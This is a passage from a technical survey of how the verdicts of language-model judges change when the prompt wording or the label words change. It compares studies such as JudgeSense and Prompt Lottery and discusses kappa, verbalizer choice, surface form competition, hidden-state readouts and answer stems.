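Judges differed widely, with losses on coherence ranging from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were not consistently steadier. On relevance, Qwen3 lost 0.032 at 8 billion parameters, 0.004 at 14 billion and 0.036 at 32 billion. Newer models were not always steadier either. Of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, the newest Gemini lost the least on average, but the fairly recent Llama 4 Scout lost the most.

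These differences overturned a claim in the first version of *JudgeSense*, which tested three Anthropic models and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. The researchers withdrew the claim after review. With 25 judges, the task and the choice of judge matter about equally.

The first version also had faults in its items and wordings. The researchers had written its 75 items into the code but described them as coming from existing benchmarks. In the paired comparisons, the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always answered A looked perfect. One factuality template asked whether the response contained errors, which reversed the meaning of Yes and No, so a judge that answered both wordings correctly counted as inconsistent. This fault was discovered because it produced nearly the same rate of apparent flips for every judge.

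The new version automatically checks that both wordings in a pair allow the same answers with the same meanings. It can't check that they call for exactly the same judgment, and no independent reviewer has examined the 40 pairs. If "accurate" and "factually correct" set slightly different standards, some of the measured loss is a reasonable response to a different question. The judges also include no OpenAI model and lean towards small and mid-sized models, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current ones.

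### Five wordings and much lower agreement

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a bleaker result. They took judge prompts from earlier work, had Claude 3 Opus write four alternatives to each, and asked people to check that the meaning was unchanged. For example, one original prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and an alternative asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". They then ran all five wordings on GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL at near-zero temperature. The 12 datasets covered dialogue, question answering and summaries.

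They report agreement mainly as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}.$$

Here $A$ is the average agreement between pairs of verdicts on the same item, and $E$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each verdict occurs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

With the wording fixed, five runs on 100 samples per model gave identical verdicts on 89.8 percent of items and a kappa of 0.89. Raising the temperature to 0.7 lowered kappa to 0.39 with the same wording. When the wording varied and the temperature was near zero, the paper's headline kappa was 0.24, but its detailed results average 0.40 across models and tasks. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the lower figure may also include disagreement between models, in which case 0.40 is the better estimate of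 how consistent a single judge is under rewording.

Agreement was highest, at 0.69, when judges checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence. It was 0.47 for the correctness of answers, between 0.26 and 0.39 for yes-or-no questions about dialogue, and 0.28 for open-ended ratings from 1 to 10. Judges seem more consistent when the criterion is concrete, although the tasks also differed in their items and scales.

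Subasic and colleagues also looked for features of the wording that predict disagreement. Prompts closer in meaning, as measured by another language model, did not produce verdicts that agreed more. None of the six features tested, such as the role given to the judge or the layout of the criteria, reliably raised agreement between models. Someone choosing a template therefore can't easily tell from its text whether it will change a judge's verdicts.

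For comparison, ten freelance annotators rated 650 items using the same reworded instructions, with at least three people per item, and their kappa was 0.80. Earlier studies of human annotation found that rewriting the guidelines lowered kappa by only about 0.09 to 0.11. This suggests that differences in wording affect people less than they affect these judges.

The size of that gap is uncertain. The paper reports rescaling the human figures to run from 0 to 1 but doesn't explain how. Kappa can be negative, so if the original range was −1 to 1, the reported 0.80 would be 0.60 on the usual scale. People would still be steadier than the judges, at 0.40, but the gap would be half as large.

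To test whether newer models are also sensitive to rewording, the researchers measured how often GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agreed with each other. The two models agreed often on factual tasks and seldom on summaries. This is little evidence of whether GPT-5.1 is sensitive to rewording, because two models can disagree even if each keeps its own verdicts under every wording.

Rewording also changed how models ranked against each other. The researchers had judges score four models under each wording and ranked the models by score. On the correctness of answers to SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, models changed rank in 43.3 percent of the comparisons between wordings. On one dialogue task the ranking never changed, even though, by kappa, ratings of dialogue were less steady than verdicts on correctness. This is probably because rankings also depend on how close the models are. A few changed verdicts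 can reorder models that are nearly tied, while large changes may leave a clear winner in place.

### Why yes-or-no verdicts look steadier than they are

Subasic and colleagues found that yes-or-no verdicts were identical more often than ratings were, but had a lower kappa. With only two options, verdicts often match by chance, especially when one of them is much more common.

Suppose a judge accepts 90 of 100 responses under each of two wordings and gives the same verdict on 88 of the 100. Chance would produce 82 matches, because both verdicts would be Yes 81 percent of the time and No 1 percent. Kappa is then $(0.88 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.33$. If the judge had accepted 50 of the 100 under each wording, chance would produce 50 matches, and the same 88 would give a kappa of 0.76.

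In the first case, the judge gives the same verdict under both wordings 88 percent of the time, but its rejections are unreliable. It rejects ten responses under each wording, and only four of them are the same, so six of the ten rejections depend on the template.

Despite the low kappa, the paper describes yes-or-no tasks as highly stable and advises against using extra wordings for them, on the grounds that the original prompt matched the majority of the five wordings in 94.7 percent of cases. Kappa can be low while agreement is high if most verdicts are Yes. The advice may suit someone who needs an average pass rate, but not someone who needs to know which responses fail.

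### Reconciling the two studies

*JudgeSense* reports losses of a few points on three of its four tasks, while *Prompt Lottery* describes agreement as collapsing. Differences in the models tested explain only part of this gap, because both papers tested Llama 3.3 70B. In *JudgeSense*, it gave the same factuality verdict under both wordings on 95.2 percent of items. Roughly half of the statements it judged are true and judges' verdicts split about evenly, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.90. In *Prompt Lottery*, the same model's kappa averaged 0.34 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.44 on yes-or-no questions about dialogue.

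The measures account for some of the difference. Correcting for chance has little effect when verdicts split evenly, as they do on factuality, but a large effect when one verdict dominates. Most replies in a dialogue dataset are probably understandable, so a few unstable rejections could lower kappa sharply. The tasks also differ, since whether a statement is true is a more definite question than whether a reply is interesting.

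The rewordings in *Prompt Lottery* are also looser than those in *JudgeSense*. They change the judge's role, the layout of the criteria, the strictness of the output format and sometimes the description of the scale. One version of a prompt may explain what a 1 and a 5 mean, while another gives only the range. Annotators rated the pairs 76 out of 100 for asking for the same task, which is high but leaves room for real differences. *Prompt Lottery* suggests that adding "easy to comprehend" could imply a stricter standard. *JudgeSense* uses one-line instructions and describes both ends of its coherence scale in every version.

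*JudgeSense* comes closer to measuring the effect of wording alone, while *Prompt Lottery* shows what could happen if two teams wrote their own prompts for the same criterion, as teams usually do. Running the *Prompt Lottery* wordings on the *JudgeSense* items would show how much of the gap between their results comes from *Prompt Lottery*'s looser rewording and how much from the difference in tasks.

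### Smaller tests and signs of stability

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each pair of responses 20 times under each of two templates. With two models and ten questions, there were 20 cases, and the majority verdict differed between templates in 5 of them (25 percent). The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 47 percent even if the cases were independent, which they weren't, because both models judged the same questions.

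The test also made changes in verdict more likely, because the responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality and the second template added step-by-step instructions, so more than the phrasing changed. The judges' verdicts also varied without any rewording. In the main experiment, at temperature 1, an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, partly because the study shuffled the order of the responses. Taking the majority of 20 trials removes most of that noise. In Yagubyan's simulation, such a majority matched the result of 50 trials about 97 percent of the time, so chance might explain one of the five changes but probably not all of them.

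Other studies describe judges as stable. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, used Qwen3.5-397B to decide whether an assistant had agreed with a claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage. They then changed the output format so that the judge wrote its evidence and reasoning before its verdict. The judge gave the same verdict in 275 of 299 conversations (92.0 percent).

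This result is more consistent with *JudgeSense* than its framing suggests. The study doesn't report how often the judge repeated its verdict on an identical prompt, but that rate can't exceed 1, so rewording reduced agreement by at most 0.08. In *JudgeSense*, the average reduction on factuality was 0.057. Nogueira and colleagues call their figure stable because different judge models agreed with each other less often, in 78 to 90 percent of cases. The 24 changed verdicts had no dominant direction, so they have little effect on the study's comparison of assistants over many conversations.

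Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, removed the list of valid scores from a prompt for rating how complete a summary is. On average across their judges and datasets, about 30 percent of the scores moved by one point. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 439 of 495 ratings either matched the human score under both prompts or missed it under both. They conclude that their evaluation system is robust to changes in the prompt.

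The 88.7 percent figure overstates how stable the ratings were, because it includes cases where the judge gave two different wrong scores. In the other 56 cases, changing the prompt turned a right score into a wrong one or the reverse. Still, many changed scores made no difference to whether the judge was correct.

Average agreement with people can be even more stable. On three datasets with human ratings, Subasic and colleagues found that switching from the original prompt to the best of the five wordings raised the correlation with those ratings by 0.02 at most. Individual verdicts changed a good deal, but the errors largely cancelled out. A developer who validates a template by its correlation with human ratings would therefore miss the instability, which is tolerable in a benchmark average if the errors cancel but is a problem when a decision depends on the verdict on a single response.

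Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the reported sensitivity to prompts may owe more to how researchers score answers than to the models. Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, or requiring an exact match, can mark a correct answer as wrong because the model phrased it differently. When they had a language model judge the answers instead, performance varied much less between prompts, and the models' rankings were more consistent.

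This is a good reason to distrust some large accuracy spreads, but it applies less well to judges. Hua and colleagues changed the prompts of the models being tested and used a judge to absorb the differences in phrasing. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this leaves open how steady the judge itself is. Rigid matching also can't explain their largest result, which was on coherence, because a valid reply there is a single digit with no synonyms, and fewer than 1 percent of any judge's replies were unreadable.

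The concern about probabilities applies more directly to slot-filling judges, but the evidence is mixed on whether reading probabilities makes them more sensitive to wording. Sclar and colleagues found that it made few-shot classifiers less sensitive. The judges in *JudgeSense* wrote their verdicts out, so their losses show that a judge can be sensitive to wording even when nobody reads its probabilities.

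## What the choice of label words changes

Whoever runs the judge can replace the label words as well as reword the instruction. People often confuse three kinds of label-word replacement, although each requires the model to do something different.

| Change | Accept / reject | What ties the words to the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Yes / No becomes True / False | Their ordinary meaning |
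| Arbitrary symbol | Yes / No becomes A / B | The template alone, as in "Answer A for correct or B for incorrect" |
| Reversal | Yes / No becomes No / Yes | The template, against their ordinary meaning |

If No means accept and Yes means reject, the margin measures the hidden state along the opposite direction, so an unchanged hidden state would give the opposite verdict on every response. The verdicts stay the same only if the new instruction moves the hidden state across the boundary between Yes and No. With A and B, the direction between the words has no built-in link to correctness, so the model has to get one from the template. Synonyms require the least adjustment, because the model already associates both pairs of words with accepting and rejecting.

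Negating the question ("Is the reply incorrect?") is also a reversal. The label words are still Yes and No, but No now means accept.

### Unrelated and swapped words in fine-tuned classifiers

Gao and colleagues tried all three kinds of change on SST-2, the film-review task, adding the template "It was \_\_\_\_." after each review. Li and colleagues later ran most of the same pairs on smaller models, including ELECTRA. Both teams fine-tuned on 16 examples per class. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over five samples of training examples, with the standard deviation in brackets.

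| Positive / negative | RoBERTa-large (Gao and colleagues) | RoBERTa-base (Li and colleagues) | ELECTRA-base (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7 (0.9) | 88.6 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.6) |
| good / bad | 92.5 (1.0) | 88.9 (0.6) | 91.0 (2.0) |
| cat / dog | 91.5 (1.4) | not tested | not tested |
| dog / cat | 86.2 (5.4) | 85.2 (2.0) | 79.6 (7.3) |
| terrible / great | 83.2 (6.9) | 82.4 (3.3) | 89.2 (1.9) |

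Replacing the label words with synonyms made almost no difference. RoBERTa-large did nearly as well with "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative, but lost another 5.3 points when the two words were swapped. Gao and colleagues could not explain why "cat" worked better as the positive label. The gap is about the size of the standard deviation for the swapped pair, so it may be partly due to the choice of training samples.

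Most of the accuracy in the swapped case came from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large scored 83.6 percent with great / terrible. The template doesn't contain the label words, so swapping them flips every answer without changing the model's probabilities, which gives 16.4 percent. Fine-tuning on 32 labelled examples raised that to 83.2 percent. The large standard deviation suggests that how well the model unlearned the usual meanings depended on which examples were used. On SNLI, assigning each label word to the wrong class lowered accuracy from 77.2 to 60.6 percent.

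ELECTRA differed in doing worse with dog / cat than with terrible / great. This may be because it learned in pretraining to spot words that don't belong, and neither animal belongs after a film review. The effect of swapping great and terrible also depended on the template. When Li and colleagues moved the label words to the front of the review, the swap lowered RoBERTa-base's score by 18.2 points instead of 6.2, and ELECTRA's by 14.7 instead of 2.2.

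A chat judge used without further training can't learn a strange verbalizer from examples. It has only the instruction to go on.

### Why automatic searches pick odd words

Gao and colleagues also had a program choose the label words. For each class, it listed the words to which RoBERTa, before fine-tuning, assigned the highest probability in the blank across that class's training examples. It kept the combinations of words that classified the training examples best, fine-tuned the model with each, and chose the one that performed best on a second set of examples, the same size as the training set.

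For film reviews, the top pairs were sensible. In order, they were "irresistible" and "pathetic", "wonderful" and "bad", and "delicious" and "bad". For SNLI, the best set was "Alright" for sentences that follow from the premise, "Watch" for neutral ones and "Except" for contradictions. The runner-up used "Hi", "Watch" and "Worse".

This procedure ignores what words mean. A word qualifies if it is probable in the blank and separates a few dozen examples, and with so many candidates, some will do so by luck. If the program lists 100 words for each of two classes, there are 10,000 possible pairs. A pair that sorts examples at random has about a 0.35 percent chance of getting at least 24 of 32 right, so about 35 pairs would reach 75 percent accuracy even if all 10,000 were useless. The second set of examples, which is just as small, removes only some of these.

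The odd words sometimes did better. The program's choices beat the hand-picked words by 2.2 points on TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, and by 2.7 on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. They lost by 1.2 points on SST-2 and 1.6 on SNLI. A label word can therefore work well after fine-tuning even if its meaning doesn't match the verdict, though a person reading the verbalizer couldn't tell why it works.

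### Synonyms that split the probability

Even a sensible label word can fail if the model gives more probability to another wording of the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only reasonable option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options. That leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", so a worse option such as "Puddle" can score higher. This division of one answer's probability among several wordings is called *surface form competition*.

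The same can happen to a judge. Suppose a template ends with "The reply is", and the model gives these probabilities to the next word:

| Accepting words | Probability | Rejecting words | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.20 | wrong | 0.25 |
| right | 0.15 | incorrect | 0.05 |
| accurate | 0.10 | | |
| Total | 0.45 | Total | 0.30 |

The same model predictions give opposite verdicts here, depending on the label words. With "correct" and "wrong", the judge compares 0.20 with 0.25 and rejects the reply, although accepting words have more probability in total. With "correct" and "incorrect", it compares 0.20 with 0.05 and accepts the reply, with a renormalised score of 0.80.

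Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by the probability it gets after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". An option then no longer scores low just because its words are rare in general. With the largest GPT-3 model and no examples, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0 to 66.7 percent on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, and from 63.6 to 71.4 percent on SST-2. On BoolQ, where the answers are yes and no, it raised accuracy from 62.5 to 64.0 percent for the largest model but lowered it from 58.5 to 53.5 percent for the smallest.

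Better accuracy doesn't prove that competition was the problem, because the division also cancels a model's general preference for common words. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, therefore worked out how much harm competition could do at most. Unlisted synonyms can hold only the probability that the listed options leave over. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two leading options, competition cannot have changed the answer when

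$$1 - \text{option mass} < p_1 - p_2.$$

In their example, "Whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", its total would reach only 0.45. For the earlier reply "210", the accepting words had 0.28 and the rejecting words 0.17, which left 0.55 for everything else. The accepting words led by only 0.11, so competition could have decided that verdict.

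Naming the options in the prompt removes most of the problem. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when instruction-tuned models saw the options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5 percent of predictions on each of three datasets. But naming the options substantially lowered accuracy for some models trained only to predict text, such as OPT 30B. A current chat judge told to answer Yes or No usually gives synonyms little probability, so when its verdicts get worse with new label words, the cause is probably something other than competition.

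### Separating a judgment from its expression

A judge that gives a wrong verdict under new label words may have assessed the response differently, or it may have made the same assessment but failed to turn it into the required word. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by examining the hidden state at the verdict slot.

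The researchers used five main models: Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On four datasets of questions with known answers (GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TriviaQA), each model wrote an answer and then judged whether it was correct. On ANLI, the models judged whether one statement follows from another, and on BeaverTails, whether a response is safe. They kept the judged text fixed and changed only the instruction, for example from "Answer Yes or No" to an instruction in which No means correct.

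The researchers compared three scores for each answer. The *verdict* score is the model's margin between the accepting and rejecting words. The *readout*, like the verdict score, measures the final hidden state along one direction, but its direction comes from labelled data. The researchers averaged the hidden states for correct answers and for wrong answers under the ordinary Yes/No instruction, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction $\mathbf{w}$. They kept $\mathbf{w}$ fixed for every other instruction.

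The third score, the *isolated judgment*, uses the same direction after removing the parts that have to do with how the model must answer. To find those parts, Jang and colleagues went through these steps:

1. Take one judged text and record its hidden state under two instructions, such as Yes/No and A/B.
2. Subtract one state from the other. The text is the same, so the difference reflects the change of instruction.
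3. Repeat this for many texts and pairs of instructions, and subtract the average difference for each pair.
4. Find the few directions along which the remaining differences vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. These directions span the *expression subspace*.
5. Remove from $\mathbf{w}$ whatever lies within that subspace.

The last step replaces $\mathbf{w}$ with $(I - EE^\top)\mathbf{w}$, where the columns of $E$ are the directions from step 4. The researchers kept every direction they could find reliably in both halves of the data, typically eight.

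A made-up case with two numbers per hidden state shows why this can work. The first number reflects whether the answer is correct, and the second reflects which word the model is about to write. Under Yes/No, a correct answer gives $(2, 3)$ and a wrong one gives $(-2, -3)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $\mathbf{w} = (4, 6)$, which scores the answers 26 and $-26$. When No means correct, the second number changes sign. The correct answer then gives $(2, -3)$ and scores $-10$, while the wrong one scores 10, so the readout ranks them backwards. The differences between instructions, $(0, 6)$ and $(0, -6)$, are only in the second number. Removing that number from $\mathbf{w}$ leaves $(4, 0)$, which scores the answers 8 and $-8$ under both instructions.

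### Synonyms cost little and reversals a lot

Jang and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to rank above correct ones. If a reversal had no effect on a model's outputs, an AUROC of 0.79 would become 0.21.

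The table shows averages over 14 pairs of model and question dataset. It excludes Gemma, which the researchers added later as a check, and two pairs with too few wrong answers.

| Accept / reject | Change | Verdict | Readout | Isolated judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes / No | none | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| True / False | synonym | 0.779 | 0.815 | 0.814 |
| Correct / Incorrect | synonym | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.815 |
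| 1 / 0 | symbol | 0.794 | 0.815 | 0.810 |
| A / B | symbol | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.808 |
| B / A | symbol | 0.726 | 0.792 | 0.805 |
| 0 / 1 | reversal | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| No / Yes | reversal | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| False / True | reversal | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| No / Yes, question negated | reversal | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

Replacing Yes and No with synonyms lowered the verdict's AUROC by 0.009, and using letters lowered it by 0.044 or 0.062. Making No mean correct lowered it by 0.171, and making False mean correct lowered it by 0.195. Reversing the digits did little harm, perhaps because 0 and 1 are less strongly linked to wrong and right in everyday use. The isolated judgment's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.82 throughout. Under each reversal, it came within 0.024 of the AUROC of a new readout trained on labelled answers for that instruction.

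Models differed greatly in how well they followed a reversal of the label words. When No meant correct, the verdict's AUROC was 0.802 for Qwen2.5-14B, only slightly below its usual level, but 0.479 for Llama. Gemma's fell from 0.801 to 0.740.

Negating the question also affected the verdict and the readout differently. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts barely changed (from 0.855 to 0.853), while its readout dropped from 0.859 to 0.174. The model had followed the negation, so its hidden state leaned towards No for correct answers. The readout had been trained when correct answers led to Yes, so it now ranked them below incorrect ones. The 7-billion-parameter version often answered as if the question had no negation. Its verdicts fell to 0.432, while its readout fell only to 0.684. The isolated judgment was about 0.83 for both models.

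Reversing the label words also lowered the verdict's AUROC on entailment and safety. When No meant that the statement follows, the verdict's AUROC on ANLI fell from 0.864 to 0.514, close to chance, while the isolated judgment reached 0.858. On BeaverTails, the same reversal lowered the verdict's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.793 and left the isolated judgment at 0.885.

### How far the evidence separates the two

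Jang and colleagues also tested whether the model's assessment, correct or not, stayed the same when the question was negated. They trained a readout to predict the model's own Yes/No verdicts instead of the true labels, removed the expression subspace, and applied the resulting readout to hidden states from the negated question. In some combinations, the model expressed the same judgment under both questions on as few as 22 percent of answers. On the answers where the two verdicts disagreed, the readout still predicted the original Yes/No verdict with a median AUROC of 0.953, so the hidden state still contained the information behind the first verdict when the model wrote the opposite one.

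Results from earlier layers fit this account. Halfway through the network, a readout trained at that depth had an AUROC of about 0.78 under Yes/No, under the reversal and under negation. Nine tenths of the way through, a readout trained there scored 0.813 under Yes/No but only 0.648 under the reversal and 0.632 under negation. The drop therefore occurs in the later layers, when the model is preparing to output a particular word.

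Removing a random subspace of the same size didn't help, and neither did removing the directions that best identify which instruction the model received. A subspace estimated from one set of wordings also worked on others. These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from discarding arbitrary parts of the hidden state.

The researchers estimated the subspace without the reversed label words or the negated correctness question, but they did include negated questions about entailment and safety. When they left those questions out too, the isolated judgment reached only 0.722 when No meant correct and 0.733 under negation. The method therefore needs some reversals in the data used to estimate the subspace, though they can come from another task.

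"Label-free" also describes only the subspace, since the main readout still needs labelled answers under the Yes/No instruction. A readout trained on labelled answers under both A/B and B/A did about as well on reversals without any subspace, so the subspace reduces the number of labels needed rather than improving accuracy.

"Judgment" may also be too strong a word for what the readout measures. The readout reached an AUROC of 0.741 at the end of the candidate answer, before the model had received any question about correctness, and 0.818 just before the verdict. Much of the signal may therefore be doubt that was already present while the model wrote the answer. The direction has some influence on the verdict. Adding it to the hidden state three quarters of the way through the network raised the margin for "correct" by 2.39 per standard deviation under Yes/No, but by only 0.46 when B meant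 correct. Going from one standard deviation below to one above raised the share of "correct" verdicts by only 9.3 percentage points under Yes/No and 2.7 when B meant correct. Jang and colleagues say they have separated judgment from expression in the hidden state but have not explained how the model computes either.

The tests covered only two-way judgments with very short verdicts, on open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that are well behind the current frontier. Qwen2.5-14B's good results under reversal suggest that stronger models may be less affected. The method also needs access to hidden states, which most commercial models don't provide. Someone who can see only the verdicts would do better to let Yes or True mean accept and to avoid negated questions, because a negated template can make a judge give the wrong verdict even when it has the knowledge to give the right one.

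### When A and B change places

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when every margin moves by the same amount. A preference for the letter A has roughly that effect, raising every statement's margin if A means True and lowering it if B means True.

In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) measured this preference while building a method for models whose probabilities are hidden. They asked the model whether a statement was true or false, listed the options "A. True" and "B. False", and told it to answer with one letter. They then swapped the two options and recorded the absolute change in the renormalised score for True on the same statement.

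| Model | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 |

For Mistral and Llama, a shift of this size would change the verdict on many close cases. Jang and colleagues used the same two models and found only a small difference in their averages, 0.744 for A/B and 0.726 for B/A. The results are compatible because a shift shared by all texts moves scores across the threshold without changing their order. The order changed more on the other tasks. Swapping the letters lowered the verdict's AUROC from 0.812 to 0.767 on entailment and from 0.889 to 0.829 on safety, so part of the effect must vary from one text to another.

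The small figure for Qwen may understate its preference. Plaud and colleagues note that its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, where a shift in the margin barely changes the renormalised score. Comparing margins would show whether Qwen has a weaker preference or just more extreme scores.

Plaud and colleagues handled the preference by randomly choosing which letter meant True for each question, so neither answer gains an advantage over a whole dataset. But each verdict still depends on the random choice, so a judge that decides which individual responses pass would need to run both versions and combine the results.

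### How TOPReward chose "True"

The robotics reward *TOPReward* is the log probability of a single label word, "True". To choose the word, its developers averaged each token's probability at the end of videos of successful episodes and at the end of videos of failed ones. "True" showed the largest difference between the two averages. It was also a single token in the vocabularies they used, so they preferred it to alternatives such as "Yes".

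This is a small version of Gao and colleagues' search, with the advantage that the chosen word has the intended meaning. It requires episodes already marked as successes or failures, even though the reward itself needs no training. The test also doesn't quite match the reward, because a difference in probability favours words that are already common, while a log probability depends on ratios. A word that rises from 0.15 on failures to 0.30 on successes gains 0.15 in probability and 0.69 in log probability. A word that rises from 0.001 to 0.02 gains only 0.019 in probability but 3.0 in log probability. The developers' test would choose the first word, although the second would give a wider gap in reward.

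The probability of "True" does depend on the task the prompt describes. On 150 successful episodes, the average reward was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which makes "True" about 29 times as probable in the first case. The developers also tried dropping the label word and scoring the probability of the instruction's text after the video, but this worked less well. They suspect that when an apple is visible, the model assigns a high probability to the word "apple" in the instruction whether or not the robot has peeled it.

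The developers used more than one pair of label words to decide whether an episode had succeeded. They measured how much the margin between "True" and "False" rose from the start of the video to the end, and combined this with the margin between "Yes" and "No" for the whole video. On 150 successes and 129 failures, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.939 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.965 with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.930 for a reward model trained on robot data. The developers still warn that results depend on the answer token, and advise rechecking the prompt and tokenizer for each new model.

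## When the model was about to write something other than a label word

A slot-filling judge returns a verdict even when the model was about to write something else entirely. The renormalised score hides this, because it doesn't reflect the option mass. Here are two invented cases:

| | Yes | No | All other tokens | Option mass | Renormalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
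| Second response | 0.00000008 | 0.00000002 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 | 0.80 |

Both responses pass with the same score and margin, so someone who stores only the score can't tell the two cases apart. In the first case, Yes was the word the model was most likely to write. In the second, the model would have written Yes about once in 12.5 million attempts, and the score is a ratio of two tiny probabilities.

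### Answering the quoted question first

Guo and colleagues found an example in a forecasting task. A model writes a note of at most 32 words about a passage from a reading test, then answers a multiple-choice question about the passage using only the note. The same model must then estimate how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The forecast is the average of the five numbers, weighted by their renormalised probabilities at the start of the reply.

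The forecasting prompt quotes the test question in full, including its closing instruction, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The request for a forecast follows, but the models often answered the question first. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of about 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about $5 \times 10^{-12}$. When the researchers let it continue, it wrote "A" and then, on the next line, "50".

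One remedy is an *answer stem*, text placed at the start of the model's reply as if the model had already written it. Here the stem was "Out of 100 such readers, about", followed by a space. The table shows results for 64 questions with one fixed note.

| Model | Items where a letter was most probable | Median option mass | Median option mass with stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | $3 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.999 |
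| Qwen3-8B | 95% | $8 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.9995 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.99999 |
| Phi-3-mini | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 0% | 0.0001 | 0.53 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 72% | 0.39 | 0.89 |

The stem also improved the forecasts. On 240 passages, the average AUROC of the three Qwen3 models rose from 0.493, no better than guessing, to 0.615. The five numbers and the renormalisation stayed the same, so the gain came from moving the verdict slot. The forecasts were still poor, with a mean squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50 percent.

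Reading the number the model eventually wrote worked less well than using the stem. Averaged over the Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B, written forecasts had an AUROC of 0.536, compared with 0.613 for the stem. The written forecasts hardly varied. For example, Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages.

To find the cause, Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted instruction to answer with a letter and kept everything else. A letter then stopped being the most probable token for all three Qwen3 models, and was the most probable on only 2 percent of items for SmolLM2 and Mistral. For Phi-3, a letter was still the most probable token on half the items until the researchers also removed the list of choices. Deleting only the choices had much less effect on the Qwen3 models, which still gave a letter the highest probability on 67 to 89 percent of items.

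Telling the model to ignore the quoted instruction was less reliable than using the stem. When the prompt put the question between BEGIN and END markers and asked the model not to answer it, Qwen3-4B's option mass was still below one half on 43 of 64 items, compared with 2 when using the stem.

High option mass doesn't guarantee a good score either. Deleting the instruction raised the median option mass above 0.999 on the Qwen3 models, but their average AUROC was only 0.565. A label word can also appear first without being the verdict. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. They tested stems on eight models and 14 benchmarks. Average accuracy rose for every model, by 1.8 to 25.9 points, although it fell on some benchmarks.

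### A useful score from almost no probability

LM-Polygraph is a software library for estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers. One of its methods, P(True), asks the model whether its own answer is right. *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.prompt* shows that the prompt offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", so a model that follows it would begin with "(A" or "(B". But the code reads the log probability of the token "True", without comparing it with that of "False".

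Guo and colleagues ran this method on 500 exam questions from MMLU and 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the Qwen3 models' most likely continuation was nearly always "(A" or "(B". On MMLU, where the quoted question asks for a letter, it was usually a bare letter. On 129 to 215 of the 500 MMLU questions, depending on the model, that letter was C or D, which can't be an answer to the True/False question. The median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ on MMLU and $5.1 \times 10^{-8}$ on TriviaQA.

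The researchers then compared several ways of reading the same judgment. The table gives the three Qwen3 models' average AUROC for telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

| What the score reads | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of "True" (the library's method) | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" against "False", at the same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
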